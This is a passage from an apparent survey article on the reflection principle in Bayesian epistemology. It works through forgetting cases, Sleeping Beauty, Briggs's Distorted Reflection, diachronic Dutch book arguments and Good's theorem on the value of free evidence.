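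The dilemma leaves out people who will still have opinions but won't be able to correct a distortion in them. In one of Maher's cases, a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that a man called Persi knows how a coin will land, but she knows that after talking to him she will be certain that he is right. Her credence in heads, on the supposition that Persi will make her certain of it, is 0.9 and not 1. Integrity requires her to hold back a little if she can, but perhaps Persi is too persuasive for that. It would be very strange to say that she then has no opinion about the coin. Her opinion will be slightly too strong, and she can foresee this today. Fatigue, fear and infatuation, which van Fraassen listed among the difficult cases, often work in the same way.

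### Jeffrey's restriction

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed a simpler response in 1988. He limited the principle to later states that the agent expects to reach through changes of mind she considers reasonable. The drug taker may then accept that she will have a credence of 0.99 that she can fly, but judge the change unreasonable and ignore that future credence. The same reply works for the mindworm, the Sirens and the ten drinks, and for Persi's listener if she considers her extra certainty unreasonable. Jeffrey didn't have to deny that any of these people will have opinions.

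The cost is that someone has to say which changes are reasonable, and Jeffrey didn't. Maher argued that each natural definition fails:

- A definition by cause might allow testimony and exclude drugs. But Persi might know nothing about the coin and be so persuasive that people believe him anyway. A drug, on the other hand, might deserve trust if a benevolent genie made the coin land in whatever way the drug led people to expect.
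- A reasonable change might be one that the agent regards as learning. Maher thought that regarding a change as learning is the same thing as satisfying the reflection principle with respect to it. On this definition nobody could violate the restricted principle, so it would be empty.
- A reasonable change might be one that it is rational to bring about. If Persi's listener can bet on the coin at the earlier stakes, talking to him is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 to her on average, and otherwise she won't bet at all. It is rational for her to talk to him even though she will end up too confident.

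The charge of emptiness is less damaging than Maher suggests. Skyrms could use the conditional form to define what it is for an agent to expect to learn something, and then work out what follows for her decisions, without claiming that every rational person must satisfy it. But a definition can't also serve as a rule for judging when people have gone wrong. Briggs later replaced Jeffrey's word "reasonable" with precise conditions. Spohn says it is by now well known that the principle holds only under restrictions, which favours Jeffrey's approach over an unrestricted defence.

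Van Fraassen's approach still has one advantage, which is clearest when the scientist could correct for her diet but doesn't intend to. Under Jeffrey's restriction, she can satisfy the principle just by classifying the coming change as unreasonable. Van Fraassen would say that she is failing to manage her opinions rationally, and this seems right, because she foresees an error that she could prevent. He did not think such failures were always serious. He compared them to cheating on one's taxes while believing it to be wrong, and allowed that people may sometimes put other things ahead of their integrity as believers.

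## Forgetting and losing track of time, 1991 to 2007

Christensen's drug, the mindworm and Persi's eloquence interfere with how a person responds to evidence. In 1991 the philosopher William Talbott described a failure of the reflection principle in which the later self reasons well but has forgotten something.

### The forgotten meal

In Briggs's version of Talbott's case, a woman is eating spaghetti for dinner. A year from now she will have forgotten the meal, but she will remember that she eats spaghetti on one evening in ten. She is sure that P1(S) will be 0.10, where S is the claim that she has spaghetti tonight. The conditional form therefore requires her to have a credence of 0.10 in S now, even though she is eating spaghetti. General reflection, which keeps present opinion within the range of foreseen later opinions, requires the same credence because 0.10 is the only later credence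 she foresees.

The later credence is faultless, because someone who knows only that she eats spaghetti one evening in ten should be 10% confident that she ate it on any given evening. Van Fraassen therefore can't defend reflection here by appealing to disability. He can't appeal to integrity either, since nobody is obliged to remember every dinner.

Van Fraassen agreed that people may sensibly discard memories they are unlikely to need. But he pointed out that, by the law of total probability, P0(S) must equal the average of P0(S | P1(S) = x) over the later credences x that she foresees. She could guarantee this by treating the later credence as irrelevant to S, but he asked why anyone would then bother to form it. She could also give it some weight and adjust the numbers until they average out, but he thought this would probably take more effort than forgetting saves. He proposed instead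 that next year she should have a definite opinion about how often she ate spaghetti and a totally vague one, covering everything from 0 to 1, about any particular evening. Her present credence must lie within that range.

This satisfies general reflection, but it requires her to ignore something she knows. Suppose that next year someone offers her an even bet of $1 that she ate spaghetti on this date. Given how rarely she eats it, she would lose 80 cents on average by accepting, but a totally vague opinion would give her no more reason to refuse than to accept. Van Fraassen asks why she would form an opinion that is irrelevant to her now. The bet provides a reason, because that opinion will be the best guide she has next year.

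The solution also works only if she is nearly certain that she will be vague. Suppose her present credence in S is 0.99, and let p be the probability she gives to having a precise credence of 0.10 next year. Under the conditional form, her present probability that she will have that credence and that S is false is 0.9 × p. This can't exceed 0.01, her present credence that S is false, so p can be at most about 0.011. If she is now certain of S, p must be 0. Van Fraassen conceded in a note that his treatment of vague opinion breaks down when someone is certain now and gives a definite chance to being definitely less confident later.

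### The road to Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius published several more cases in 2003. In one that Briggs recounts, monks escort a traveller to Shangri-La by a route that depends on a fair coin. If it lands heads, they go through the mountains and she keeps her memories of the trip. If it lands tails, they go by sea, and the monks then replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain path the traveller, who knows the whole arrangement, is certain of her route. After she arrives, her credence that she came through the mountains will return to 1/2, because she would remember the mountains even if she had come by sea.

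This traveller's credence falls even though nobody tampers with her memory, because the monks would have done so if the coin had landed differently. The size of the fall depends on how reliable their procedure is. Suppose it works with probability r, and otherwise leaves the memories of the sea in place. When she arrives remembering mountains, her credence that she crossed them should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5r), or 1/(1 + r). If the procedure always works, this is 1/2. If it works one time in a hundred, it is about 0.99, so a remote possibility of false memories lowers her credence only slightly.

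Van Fraassen's appeal to vagueness is much less plausible here, because the fair coin gives the traveller a precise later credence. Briggs finds that in both this case and the spaghetti case, the agent expects to end up less confident than she would be if she conditionalized her present credences on what she will learn. The traveller is certain on the mountain path, so a conditionalizer in her place would stay certain.

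### A prisoner with two clocks

Another of Arntzenius's cases, which he credited to John Collins, involves no loss of memory. A prisoner has two clocks that both run at the right speed. Clock A reads 6 p.m. and clock B reads 7 p.m., and he thinks each equally likely to be right. He knows that the light will go out at midnight if a fair coin landed heads and stay on if it landed tails.

In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2018, first version 2004), Halpern works out what the prisoner will believe when it is really 11:30. The light will still be on, but if clock A is right, he won't be able to rule out that midnight has passed.

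| Clock that is right | Readings of A and B at 11:30 | Possibilities he can't rule out | Credence in heads | Credence that B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11:30 and 12:30 | A and heads, A and tails, B and tails | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 10:30 and 11:30 | all four combinations | 1/2 | 1/2 |

His present credence in heads is 1/2, but his expectation of his credence at 11:30 is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, so the expectation form fails. The conditional form fails even more strikingly. At 11:30 he will have a credence of 1/3 that clock B is right, but only if clock A is in fact the right one. Conditional on his having that credence at 11:30, he should now be certain that B is wrong.

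Halpern denies that this gives the prisoner a reason to distrust his later beliefs. The prisoner won't know when it is 11:30, so he won't be able to tell which of his beliefs he held then. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane trace such failures to the same source in *Stopping to reflect*, a 2004 paper reprinted in 2016. In their terms, 11:30 is not a "stopping time" for the prisoner, because when it arrives he will still be unsure that it has.

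Halpern supports this diagnosis by changing the story. Suppose the prisoner knows that clock A is right but doesn't know whether the clock the jailer uses to turn out the light agrees with A or B. At 11:30 the light will be out only if the jailer's clock agrees with B and the coin landed heads, which has probability 1/4. The prisoner's credence in heads will be 1 if the light is out and 1/3 if it is on. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as the expectation form requires. *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* argues more generally that a principle of this kind must mention someone's later credences but need not mention when she will hold them.

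### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to many philosophers in 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget Monday. The question is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

Elga's answer is 1/3. He argued that Beauty should think heads and tails equally likely if she learned it was Monday, and Monday and Tuesday equally likely if she learned the coin had landed tails. The three possible wakings are therefore equally likely, and the coin landed heads in only one of them. Others answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake up and so learns nothing relevant when she does.

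If Elga is right, Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 whenever she wakes, yet her credence on Sunday should be 1/2. She therefore violates general reflection even though she expects no surprise. Halpern describes a more extreme version, in which the coin has a 99% chance of landing heads but the experimenters will wake her 9,900 times if it lands tails. By Elga's reasoning, she goes to sleep 99% confident of heads, knowing she will wake up 99% confident of tails.

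The answer 1/2 avoids this conflict but can lead to another. David Lewis, who defended this answer, held that Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 if she is told that it is Monday. If the experimenters always tell her this on Monday, she can foresee the rise on Sunday, and she can't explain it by saying that she lost track of the date.

Sure-loss arguments don't settle the matter, because which answer loses money depends on whether a second waking counts as a second bet. Halpern reports a set of bets that Christopher Hitchcock devised against a Beauty whose credence stays at 1/2. On Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails. Each time she wakes, she pays $10 for a ticket that pays $20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and gains $10. If it lands tails, she gains $15 and loses $10 twice. She loses $5 either way, although her credence never changed. Halpern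 replies with bets against Elga's answer. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads, and on waking she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails, but the bookmaker settles this second bet only once, however often she wakes. She again loses $5 either way.

### When general reflection is guaranteed

Halpern proved that general reflection holds for an agent who always knows the time and forgets nothing. He models a situation as a set of complete possible histories, each with a probability. At every moment in a history, the agent is in an information state, which contains all the information she has at that moment. She always knows the time if she is never in the same information state at two different times, whether in the same history or in different ones. She forgets nothing if her current information state always determines the sequence of states she has been through.

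The proof starts with an arbitrary later time. Since she will know what time it is then, each history puts her in exactly one of the information states she could be in, so these states partition the histories. Since she forgets nothing, no history she has ruled out will become possible for her again. She therefore conditionalizes on a member of a partition, and the basic proof for conditionalizers applies.

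The result fails without perfect memory, even for someone who always knows the date. In Halpern's example, an agent sees a coin land heads and is certain of it, but she knows that in a year she will have forgotten and her credence in heads will be 1/2.

When the agent may not know the time, the model needs a further rule, because a single history can contain several moments that she can't tell apart. Halpern and Mark Tuttle had proposed a rule under which a history keeps its probability however many such moments it contains. This gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads. A rival rule, which generalizes Elga's answer, gives each moment the full probability of its history and then rescales. The tails history counts twice, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Halpern proved that if the agent forgets nothing, general reflection holds under the Halpern and Tuttle rule even when she loses track of time,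 but it can fail under the rival rule.

Halpern's model of Beauty's case also fits a person who forgets nothing but doesn't notice time passing, and so can't tell whether one round or two have gone by. For this reason, he doesn't attribute the failure of reflection in her case to the drug.

He counts the survival of general reflection in favour of the Halpern and Tuttle rule. The support is modest, as the prisoner's case illustrates. None of the prisoner's possible histories contains two moments that he can't tell apart, so both rules give him the credences in the table. General reflection holds because his present credence of 1/2 in heads is at the upper end of the range from 1/3 to 1/2. But he can still predict that his credence at 11:30 will on average be lower than it is now.

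### Deferring to a self who knows less

*Superconditioning* (2024) reports that many philosophers respond to forgetting by restricting the principle to cases where the agent gains information. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, thought this was too restrictive, because a later self who has forgotten something may still know a great deal worth deferring to. He distinguished trusting an advisor's information from trusting her judgement, meaning how she forms opinions from the information she has. Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance but doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. If you trust her judgement, you should adopt the credence in rain she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an advisor you treat this way a guru.

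For a later self, let P′ be a set of credences that one might have at the later time, and let X be the information that one has now but will then lack. Elga's principle is

P0(A | my later credences are P′) = P′(A | X).

In the spaghetti case, X is the woman's vivid memory of tonight's dinner. Suppose her later self thinks there is a 90% chance that she would have had such a memory if she had eaten spaghetti, and a 0.1% chance if she had not. Then

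P′(S | X) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.09/0.0909, or about 0.99.

She can be confident about her dinner while fully accepting that her later credence will be 0.10. The same treatment works for Shangri-La, since the arriving traveller would be certain she had taken the mountain route if she could add what she saw on the path to her evidence.

The principle is most useful when someone will both gain and lose information. Suppose the woman feels ill after the spaghetti, and by next year she will have had an allergy test but forgotten the illness. A rule that applies only when no information is lost doesn't cover her later opinion about whether she is allergic. Under Elga's principle, she should adopt the credence that the test result would support once her later self took tonight's illness into account. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023), Spohn instead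 adds a similar, backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

Elga's principle assumes complete trust in the later self's judgement, and he thought such trust was seldom reasonable. For example, if he learned that a forecaster was confident it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

It also doesn't cover losing track of time. Elga simplified the prisoner's case to one in which someone without a watch is waiting for a train. She is 50% confident that the train will ever come, and sure that if it does, it will come in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes she will suspect that the hour is already up, and her confidence will have fallen to, say, 40%. She can foresee this, but she shouldn't lower her confidence now. Adding her present information to her later credences doesn't help. She now knows that she has only just started waiting, but after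 55 minutes that will be false. Her later self needs to know that exactly 55 minutes have passed, which isn't true yet.

Elga therefore added a separate repair, under which the agent should match her later self's credence conditional on both X and the correct time (and on her identity, if she might lose track of who she is). Given that only 55 minutes have passed, the absence of a train is no evidence that it isn't coming, so the later credence returns to 50%. The repair also makes the prisoner's later credences trustworthy. If the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, then conditional on its being 11:30, his credence in heads is 1/2 and his credence that clock B is right is 0.

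Applied to Beauty, this amended principle favours 1/3, the answer that general reflection seemed to rule out. If she thinks Monday and Tuesday equally likely given tails, a waking credence in heads of 1/3 makes her credence in heads given that it is Monday 1/2, which matches her credence on Sunday. A waking credence of 1/2 makes it (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, which does not. Halpern can resist this result because he and Tuttle gave no separate probabilities to Monday and Tuesday within the tails history, so on their rule Beauty has no definite credence in heads given that it is Monday. He also argues that even if she had one, it could differ from the credence she should have on learning that it is Monday.

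## When the principle holds and what a sure loss shows, 1988 to 2023

Elga's repairs specify what information an agent should add to her later credences before she relies on them. Briggs asked when those credences need no correction, and how large the correction should be when they do need one. Jeffrey had answered the first question only vaguely, by restricting the principle to reasonable changes of mind.

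### Conditions for full trust

Briggs's Qualified Reflection keeps van Fraassen's formula, P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r, but binds an agent only if she is now certain of two things about every piece of evidence E that she might receive:

1. Her later credence in A given E will equal her present credence in A given E.
2. If she becomes certain of E, E will be true.

Under these assumptions, the agent is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Briggs also assumes that the agent can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to respond to evidence. The qualified principle then follows from the probability axioms and the remaining assumptions of the proof for conditionalizers.

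Whether an agent should defer to her future self can depend on how she regards the coming change. Briggs gives the example of an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would make her believe in God. If she thinks the university would ruin her standards of evidence, the first condition fails and she needn't defer to the believer she would become. But if she thinks she is bad at noticing evidence about God and that the university would teach her to notice it, both conditions can hold, in which case she should defer.

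The principle is harder to accept in a case from the philosopher Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reason. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her credence will fall to 0.01 and a 20% chance that it will rise to 0.95. If she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence, her credence now should be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 0.20. Bovens's case suggests she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, since expecting evidence is different from having it. Briggs sides with the principle. That seems right, because the record of other small-town scientists is evidence the scientist already has.

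### A formula for partial trust

Qualified Reflection gives no advice to someone with even a slight suspicion that she will fail to conditionalize, which includes nearly everyone. Briggs therefore added a second principle, Distorted Reflection:

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that her evidence will support. To calculate it, take each piece of evidence that she might have when her credence is r, and let W be the combination of that evidence with P1(A) = r. Then

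D = the sum over all W of [r − P0(A | W)] × P0(W) / P0(P1(A) = r).

Return to the agent who will move to 0.6 after a wet forecast and 0.2 after a dry one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that her tea contains a drug that will bring her to 0.6 whatever the forecast is. She will then reach 0.6 if the forecast is wet, which has probability 0.5, or if it is dry and the drug is in her tea, which has probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. So

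D = [(0.6 − 0.6) × 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.01] / 0.51, or about 0.008.

Supposing that her future credence in rain will be 0.6, her current credence in rain should be about 0.592, so a small chance of the drug makes little difference.

The same small chance can matter a great deal when she would seldom reach the later credence on good evidence. In Briggs's version of the flying drug, the only evidence that could support a credence of 0.99 in flight is God descending from the clouds to announce it. The woman gives this a chance of 1 in 1,000, and on any other evidence her credence that she can fly would be 0.001. The drug would make her believe that she had witnessed the announcement. If there is a 1% chance that she will take it, a later credence of 0.99 is about ten times as likely to come from the drug as from God. D is then about 0.90, and her present credence that she can fly, supposing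 her later credence will be 0.99, should be only about 0.09. If the chance that she will take the drug is 1 in 10,000, D falls to about 0.09 and that credence should be about 0.90.

Briggs gets a D of 0.05 for the listener whom the eloquent Persi will convince, because Persi will guess right half the time in the 10% of cases where he doesn't know how the coin landed. Her credence in heads, supposing that he will make her certain of it, should therefore be 0.95, slightly above Maher's 0.9. Briggs also considers a Persi who talks faster when he is guessing. The listener will then be entirely right to believe the slow reports and badly wrong to believe the fast ones, but D is still 0.05, so a slight error that is sure to happen can call for the same correction as a large one that is unlikely.

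D can also be zero when the agent expects to make mistakes. Green and Hitchcock had described "Rational Joe", who knows that he sometimes misjudges his evidence but thinks he is as likely to overestimate its force as to underestimate it. His expected errors cancel, so he satisfies the original principle. Briggs calls this a lucky coincidence because it reflects Joe's ignorance of how he will go wrong rather than confidence in his later judgement.

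The formula follows from the probability axioms alone, so it can't show that anyone is irrational who wasn't already violating those axioms. D works out to r minus the credence that the formula is supposed to deliver. Briggs compares the formula's use to that of Bayes's theorem, which expresses a probability that is hard to estimate in terms of others that are easier to estimate.

### Reflection as a mark of learning

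Skyrms's use of the principle to identify learning also covers what he called black-box learning, in which someone expects her credence to change but can't list the evidence she might get, as when she is about to think a question over. Qualified Reflection doesn't apply to her because she has no partition to conditionalize on, but she can still consider whether she would endorse a credence of 0.6, supposing she will arrive at it.

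Huttegger (2013) develops this view in *In Defense of Reflection*, arguing that nobody can violate the principle while expecting to form her later credences in an epistemically rational way, meaning one that is rational if only consistency and accuracy matter. On his reading, a sure-loss argument only shows that someone puts different prices on bets that are equivalent by her own standards, not what she should do about it. The counterexamples seem to lead to absurdity only if she has to restore consistency by changing her present credences. Ulysses foresees that his beliefs will become irrational, and the betting argument correctly shows this, but he can keep his present beliefs and have his crew tie him to the mast.

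Huttegger also derives the principle without mentioning bets. Suppose the agent expects to jump to 0.9 after a wet forecast that supports only 0.6. Measure the error of a credence in rain by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Given a wet forecast, the error she now expects is

- 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 at a credence of 0.9
- 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 at a credence of 0.6.

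She now expects that she would be more accurate tonight if she replaced 0.9 with 0.6 whenever her credence was 0.9. To do this, she would need to know only her later credence. A correction of this kind is available whenever a possible later credence x differs from P0(A | P1(A) = x), so only someone who satisfies the conditional form expects that no such correction would make her later credences more accurate.

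In his argument from squared penalties, Goldstein considered only corrections that add the same amount to every later estimate, so for a single claim the argument yielded only the expectation form. Huttegger lets the correction vary with the later credence. He also shows that, given some technical conditions, the argument works not just for squared penalties but for every measure of error on which an agent expects her present credence to be more accurate than any other fixed number.

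This explains what is wrong with a distortion that the agent could correct, but it explains much less about one that she can't. Huttegger accepts that other considerations may outweigh accuracy. He counts forgetting as a kind of epistemic irrationality that people may sensibly tolerate because avoiding it would be too burdensome. That seems harsh on the woman who forgets that she ate spaghetti, since her later credence is the best she can form from what she remembers.

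### Trusting an earlier self

Spohn prefers to call forgetting arational, since it breaks no rule for responding to evidence and simply falls outside such rules. He thinks a theory of rationality can still say how a person should deal with it, by turning the reflection principle around. If her later credences P1 are worse placed than her earlier credences P0, then

P1(A | my earlier credences were P0) = P0(A).

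If the woman finds a diary next year showing that she was certain she was eating spaghetti that evening, she should become certain of it again. If she finds no diary, her credence should equal the average of the earlier credences she might have had. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she was certain she was eating spaghetti and a 90% chance that she was certain she wasn't, so the average is 0.10. Spohn sees the same principle behind archives, museums and the invention of writing, which all help people learn from a time when they knew more.

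Spohn combines the two directions into a full reflection principle. When an agent supposes that her credences at another time are P′, she should adopt P′ if she considers those credences better than her present ones, and otherwise keep her own. The principle covers every change only if each one is either favourable or unfavourable. He argues that each one is, because credences are judged by one standard, truth. Suppose someone is firmly convinced that she will be healthy next year, but expects that tomorrow, with no new information, she will be equally convinced of the opposite. She can't regard the two opinions as equally good. The switch looks arbitrary to her now, which gives her a reason to distrust it.

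Persi's listener poses a problem for this scheme. Her credence in heads is 0.5 now and will be 1 if he reports heads. Under Spohn's principle, when she supposes that she will reach the later state, her credence should be 1 if she considers that state superior and 0.5 if she considers it inferior. Briggs's formula gives 0.95, which is clearly the better answer. Spohn would divide mixed changes into steps, so that the listener first learns something from Persi and then becomes overconfident. Spohn complains that Distorted Reflection takes two steps at once.

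Dividing a change into steps doesn't always help, as Spohn recognizes. If someone first forgets one thing and then learns another, her present self can neither adopt her final credences nor ignore them. She has to work out what she would have believed if she had learned the new thing without forgetting the old one. In simple cases she can use Elga's principle and add the lost information back, but Spohn regards the general problem as unsolved.

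Spohn also leaves it to the agent to judge which of her states is superior, so he does not have to define a reasonable change of mind, a task Maher had thought impossible. The drawback is that a person who wrongly thinks brainwashing would improve her judgement can satisfy the full principle by deferring to her brainwashed self.

### A loss shared by two people

These results still leave van Fraassen's betting argument to explain, since it makes no exception for drugs or forgetting. In 1991 Christensen explained it by comparing a person's credences at two different times to the credences of two friends. Suppose one friend is 60% confident of rain and the other is 40% confident. A bookmaker charges the first friend 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and pays the second 40 cents for an identical ticket. The tickets cancel, so the friends together lose 20 cents whatever the weather.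 Neither is irrational, because they merely disagree. Christensen held that someone who changes her mind likewise disagrees with her earlier self, and that this inconsistency is no more of a fault than inconsistency between friends.

This would also undermine the betting argument for conditionalization, which likewise compares credences at two times. Briggs thinks that goes too far, because people can draw inferences and make plans over time only if their earlier and later selves fit together better than two strangers. Briggs therefore looked for a difference between the two arguments.

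### Incoherence and self-doubt

Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is incoherent, since her beliefs can't both be true. But if she only believes that she holds such a contradictory pair of beliefs, what she believes about herself could be true. Briggs calls this self-doubt. A bookmaker can also guarantee that a self-doubting person loses money, so a sure loss doesn't by itself prove incoherence.

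Briggs's suppositional test distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. It holds fixed the bets that the agent's actual credences lead her to accept, and evaluates them in every possible situation, including those in which her credences are different. If she would lose in every situation, she is incoherent. If she would gain in some, the sure loss shows only that she doubts herself.

We can apply the test to the earlier example of van Fraassen's strategy, in which the agent's present credence in A was 0.40 on the supposition that her later credence would be 0.20. If her later credence turns out to be something else, she has made only the two opening bets and has lost 3 cents. But those two bets would gain her 69 cents if her later credence were 0.20 and A were true, so by the test she is merely self-doubting.

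The earlier bets against the agent who will overreact to a wet forecast give a different result. Following Lewis, Briggs assumes that the agent can't be mistaken about her evidence. If she hears "wet", the only situations to consider are those with a wet forecast, and she loses 20 cents in each. If she hears "dry", she loses 10 cents in every situation with a dry forecast. Violating conditionalization therefore counts as incoherence. An agent who violates reflection only suspects that she will violate conditionalization in the future, and Briggs thinks this suspicion is often entirely reasonable.

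Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that the difference depends on what the agent will know about herself. Suppose she will know, when the time comes, whether her credence in A is 0.20. This knowledge is then part of her evidence, so the test holds it fixed, as it did the forecast. She loses 11 cents in every situation that counts if her credence is 0.20, and 3 cents in every one if it is not, so the test now classifies her as incoherent.

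Yet self-knowledge can't have made her incoherent. In Mahtani's version of the spaghetti case, the woman only suspects that she will forget her dinner. If she does forget, she will be offered a bet next year, and her response will reveal her credence to her. If she was coherent before anyone planned to offer her the bet, she is surely still coherent once the plan is made.

Briggs accepted this result in correspondence. On this reply, a coherent agent must be certain that she will conditionalize, and conditionalizing by luck isn't enough. Mahtani answers with the example of a chess spectator. A master tells the spectator that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves, and she knows the rules well enough to work out which. She quickly works out the right answer but isn't quite certain that she reasoned correctly. It would be unreasonable to call her incoherent. The reply also defeats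 the purpose of the test, because it makes suspecting oneself of incoherence a way of being incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the betting arguments for conditionalization and reflection either both succeed or both fail.

### Mistakes about one's own credences

Rescorla agrees that the suppositional test fails, but he again separates the two arguments, on different grounds. He has already pointed out that van Fraassen's bookmaker may be mistaken about the agent's later credence, and he adds that the agent may be too. For example, a defence lawyer may be highly confident that his client is guilty and yet convince himself that he isn't confident of it.

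Rescorla therefore changes the betting model so that the agent and the bookmaker become certain of the same piece of evidence, which may be false. A loss counts as sure only if it occurs no matter which piece of evidence they accept and which piece is true. He shows that an agent who updates in any way other than conditionalization still faces a sure loss. An agent who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the probability axioms doesn't, even if she violates reflection.

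In the example, suppose that she and the bookmaker become certain that her later credence in A is 0.20. If she conditionalizes on this, her credence in A becomes 0.40, because that was her credence on the supposition, so she is now wrong about what her credence is. When the bookmaker offers 20 cents for her bet on A, she refuses because she values it at 40 cents. The trade that was meant to guarantee her loss therefore doesn't happen, and her opening bets still gain 69 cents if A is true and her later credence really is 0.20.

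Rescorla holds that the relevant outcomes are those that are possible from the agent's point of view. This is his answer to the objection that the case can't arise for someone who in fact always knows her own credences. For example, someone who doubts that the morning star is the evening star may bet against it. She could never have won, since both are Venus, but nobody would say that she had accepted a sure loss in the sense that shows irrationality.

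He allows that the argument for reflection may succeed against an agent who could not be mistaken about her own credences, even from her own point of view, but he finds this harmless because nobody is like that. But if such an agent were about to take the flying drug, she should still refuse to adopt her later credence of 0.99. It would be odd if ordinary people were entitled to refuse only because they might misread their own minds. Huttegger's account fits this case better. The agent would face a sure loss, and the loss would show that she expects to respond badly to her evidence. She does expect this, and it is not a fault in her now.

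Zollman and Dorst found that the result also depends on what the bookmaker may do. In their earlier example, the agent will learn of heads but not of tails, and she won't know it if her credence is still 0.5. Today a bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents. Tomorrow, if her price for such a ticket is still 50 cents, he sells her two. She loses 50 cents either way. She could avoid the loss by noticing her own price, but then she would no longer violate reflection. If the bookmaker must instead fix all his offers in advance, he can't guarantee that she loses.

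An agent who always knows her own credences has no such protection. If the coin lands tails, she will come to take seriously a possibility she now rules out: that it landed heads without her learning of it. The bookmaker can exploit her even if he fixes his offers in advance. Zollman and Dorst conclude that failures of self-knowledge can sustain a violation of reflection only if the agent also can't count on acting according to her credences. Otherwise she soon learns her credences from her own choices.

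In *Reflection and conditionalization*, a comment on Rescorla's paper, van Fraassen (2023) defends principles that Rescorla rejects, appealing to the practical requirements that coherence and updating policies have to meet. He grants that Rescorla's results have value, but places that value on the border between formal epistemology and theories of cognition. If he is right about this, the results may describe fallible minds correctly without showing that a good policy for changing one's opinions could violate reflection.

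### Whether a later self has special standing

Christensen's comparison with two friends raises a question the betting dispute leaves open, which is whether an agent should treat her later self differently from other people she might consult. If she should trust her later self only when that self is well informed and reasons well, the same is true of anyone else. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss both defended a view of this kind in 2015, under the names time-slice rationality and time-slice epistemology. As Spohn describes it, the view holds that all requirements of rationality concern a person at a single time, and that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should influence her in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. The reflection principle fits the first claim, since it constrains only present credences. But the second claim makes the principle redundant,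 because a general rule for deferring to experts already covers one's later self.

Hedden's defence also relies on the assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational set of credences. Rational people then differ only in their evidence, and one is an expert for another if she has at least as much of it. The woman should ignore the opinion she will have next year about her dinner because she will have less evidence about it by then, just as she should ignore the opinion of a stranger who wasn't there.

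Spohn thinks that anyone who assumes there are uniquely rational starting credences should show what they are, and he doubts that anyone can. Without that assumption, he argues, a person can assess her own later self more easily than she can assess a neighbour. She can follow the changes from her present credences to her later ones and judge whether each is for the better. A neighbour may have started from quite different credences, so that neither of them is better placed overall, and a rule about experts then gives no advice.

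Briggs's point about planning suggests another difference. Suppose the agent decides tonight that she will carry an umbrella tomorrow if the forecast is wet. She has to be able to endorse that plan, and she can't make one for a stranger. If she plans to adopt a credence of 0.9 in rain after a wet forecast but thinks the forecast supports only 0.6, her plan is defective, and she can correct it tonight. Huttegger notes that one can read P1 as the credences an agent plans to have or as the credences she is certain she will have. On the first reading, the planning reply supports reflection. It gives her no reason to trust a credence she merely predicts, such as one a drug will cause, and in that case her later self is like any other witness.

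A defender of the time-slice view can accept this much, since the agent has the plan now and can check it against her present credences. The disagreement is about what happens the next day, after she hears the forecast. If she then abandons a sound plan for no reason, Briggs would say her earlier and later selves fail to cohere. On the time-slice view, she is at fault only if her new credences don't fit the evidence she has by then.

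## Deferring to a self that doubts its own judgment, 1967 to 2026

An agent who waits for the forecast before deciding whether to carry an umbrella leaves the decision to her later self. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard justification for waiting in 1967, when he proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probability. Skyrms examined this theorem using the mindworm. Its proof requires a later self who conditionalizes on a partition, and such a self can always work out what her credences should be. Real people often can't, so philosophers have asked how far someone can defer to a later self who doubts her own judgement.

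### What free evidence is worth

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. As Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Ayer imagined a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse will win, given only that the champion jockey is riding, may differ from the probability given everything the bettor knows about the race. Ayer was criticizing the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view both figures are correct, and it is hard to see why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that she can expect to make better decisions with it.

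Suppose carrying an umbrella costs the agent $3 in inconvenience, and getting wet would cost her $10. Her credence in rain is 0.4, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of $4. If she must decide now, she takes the umbrella and pays $3. If she waits, a wet forecast will raise her credence to 0.6, and she will take the umbrella for $3 because leaving it would cost an expected $6. A dry forecast will lower her credence to 0.2, and she will leave the umbrella at an expected cost of $2. She thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = $2.50.

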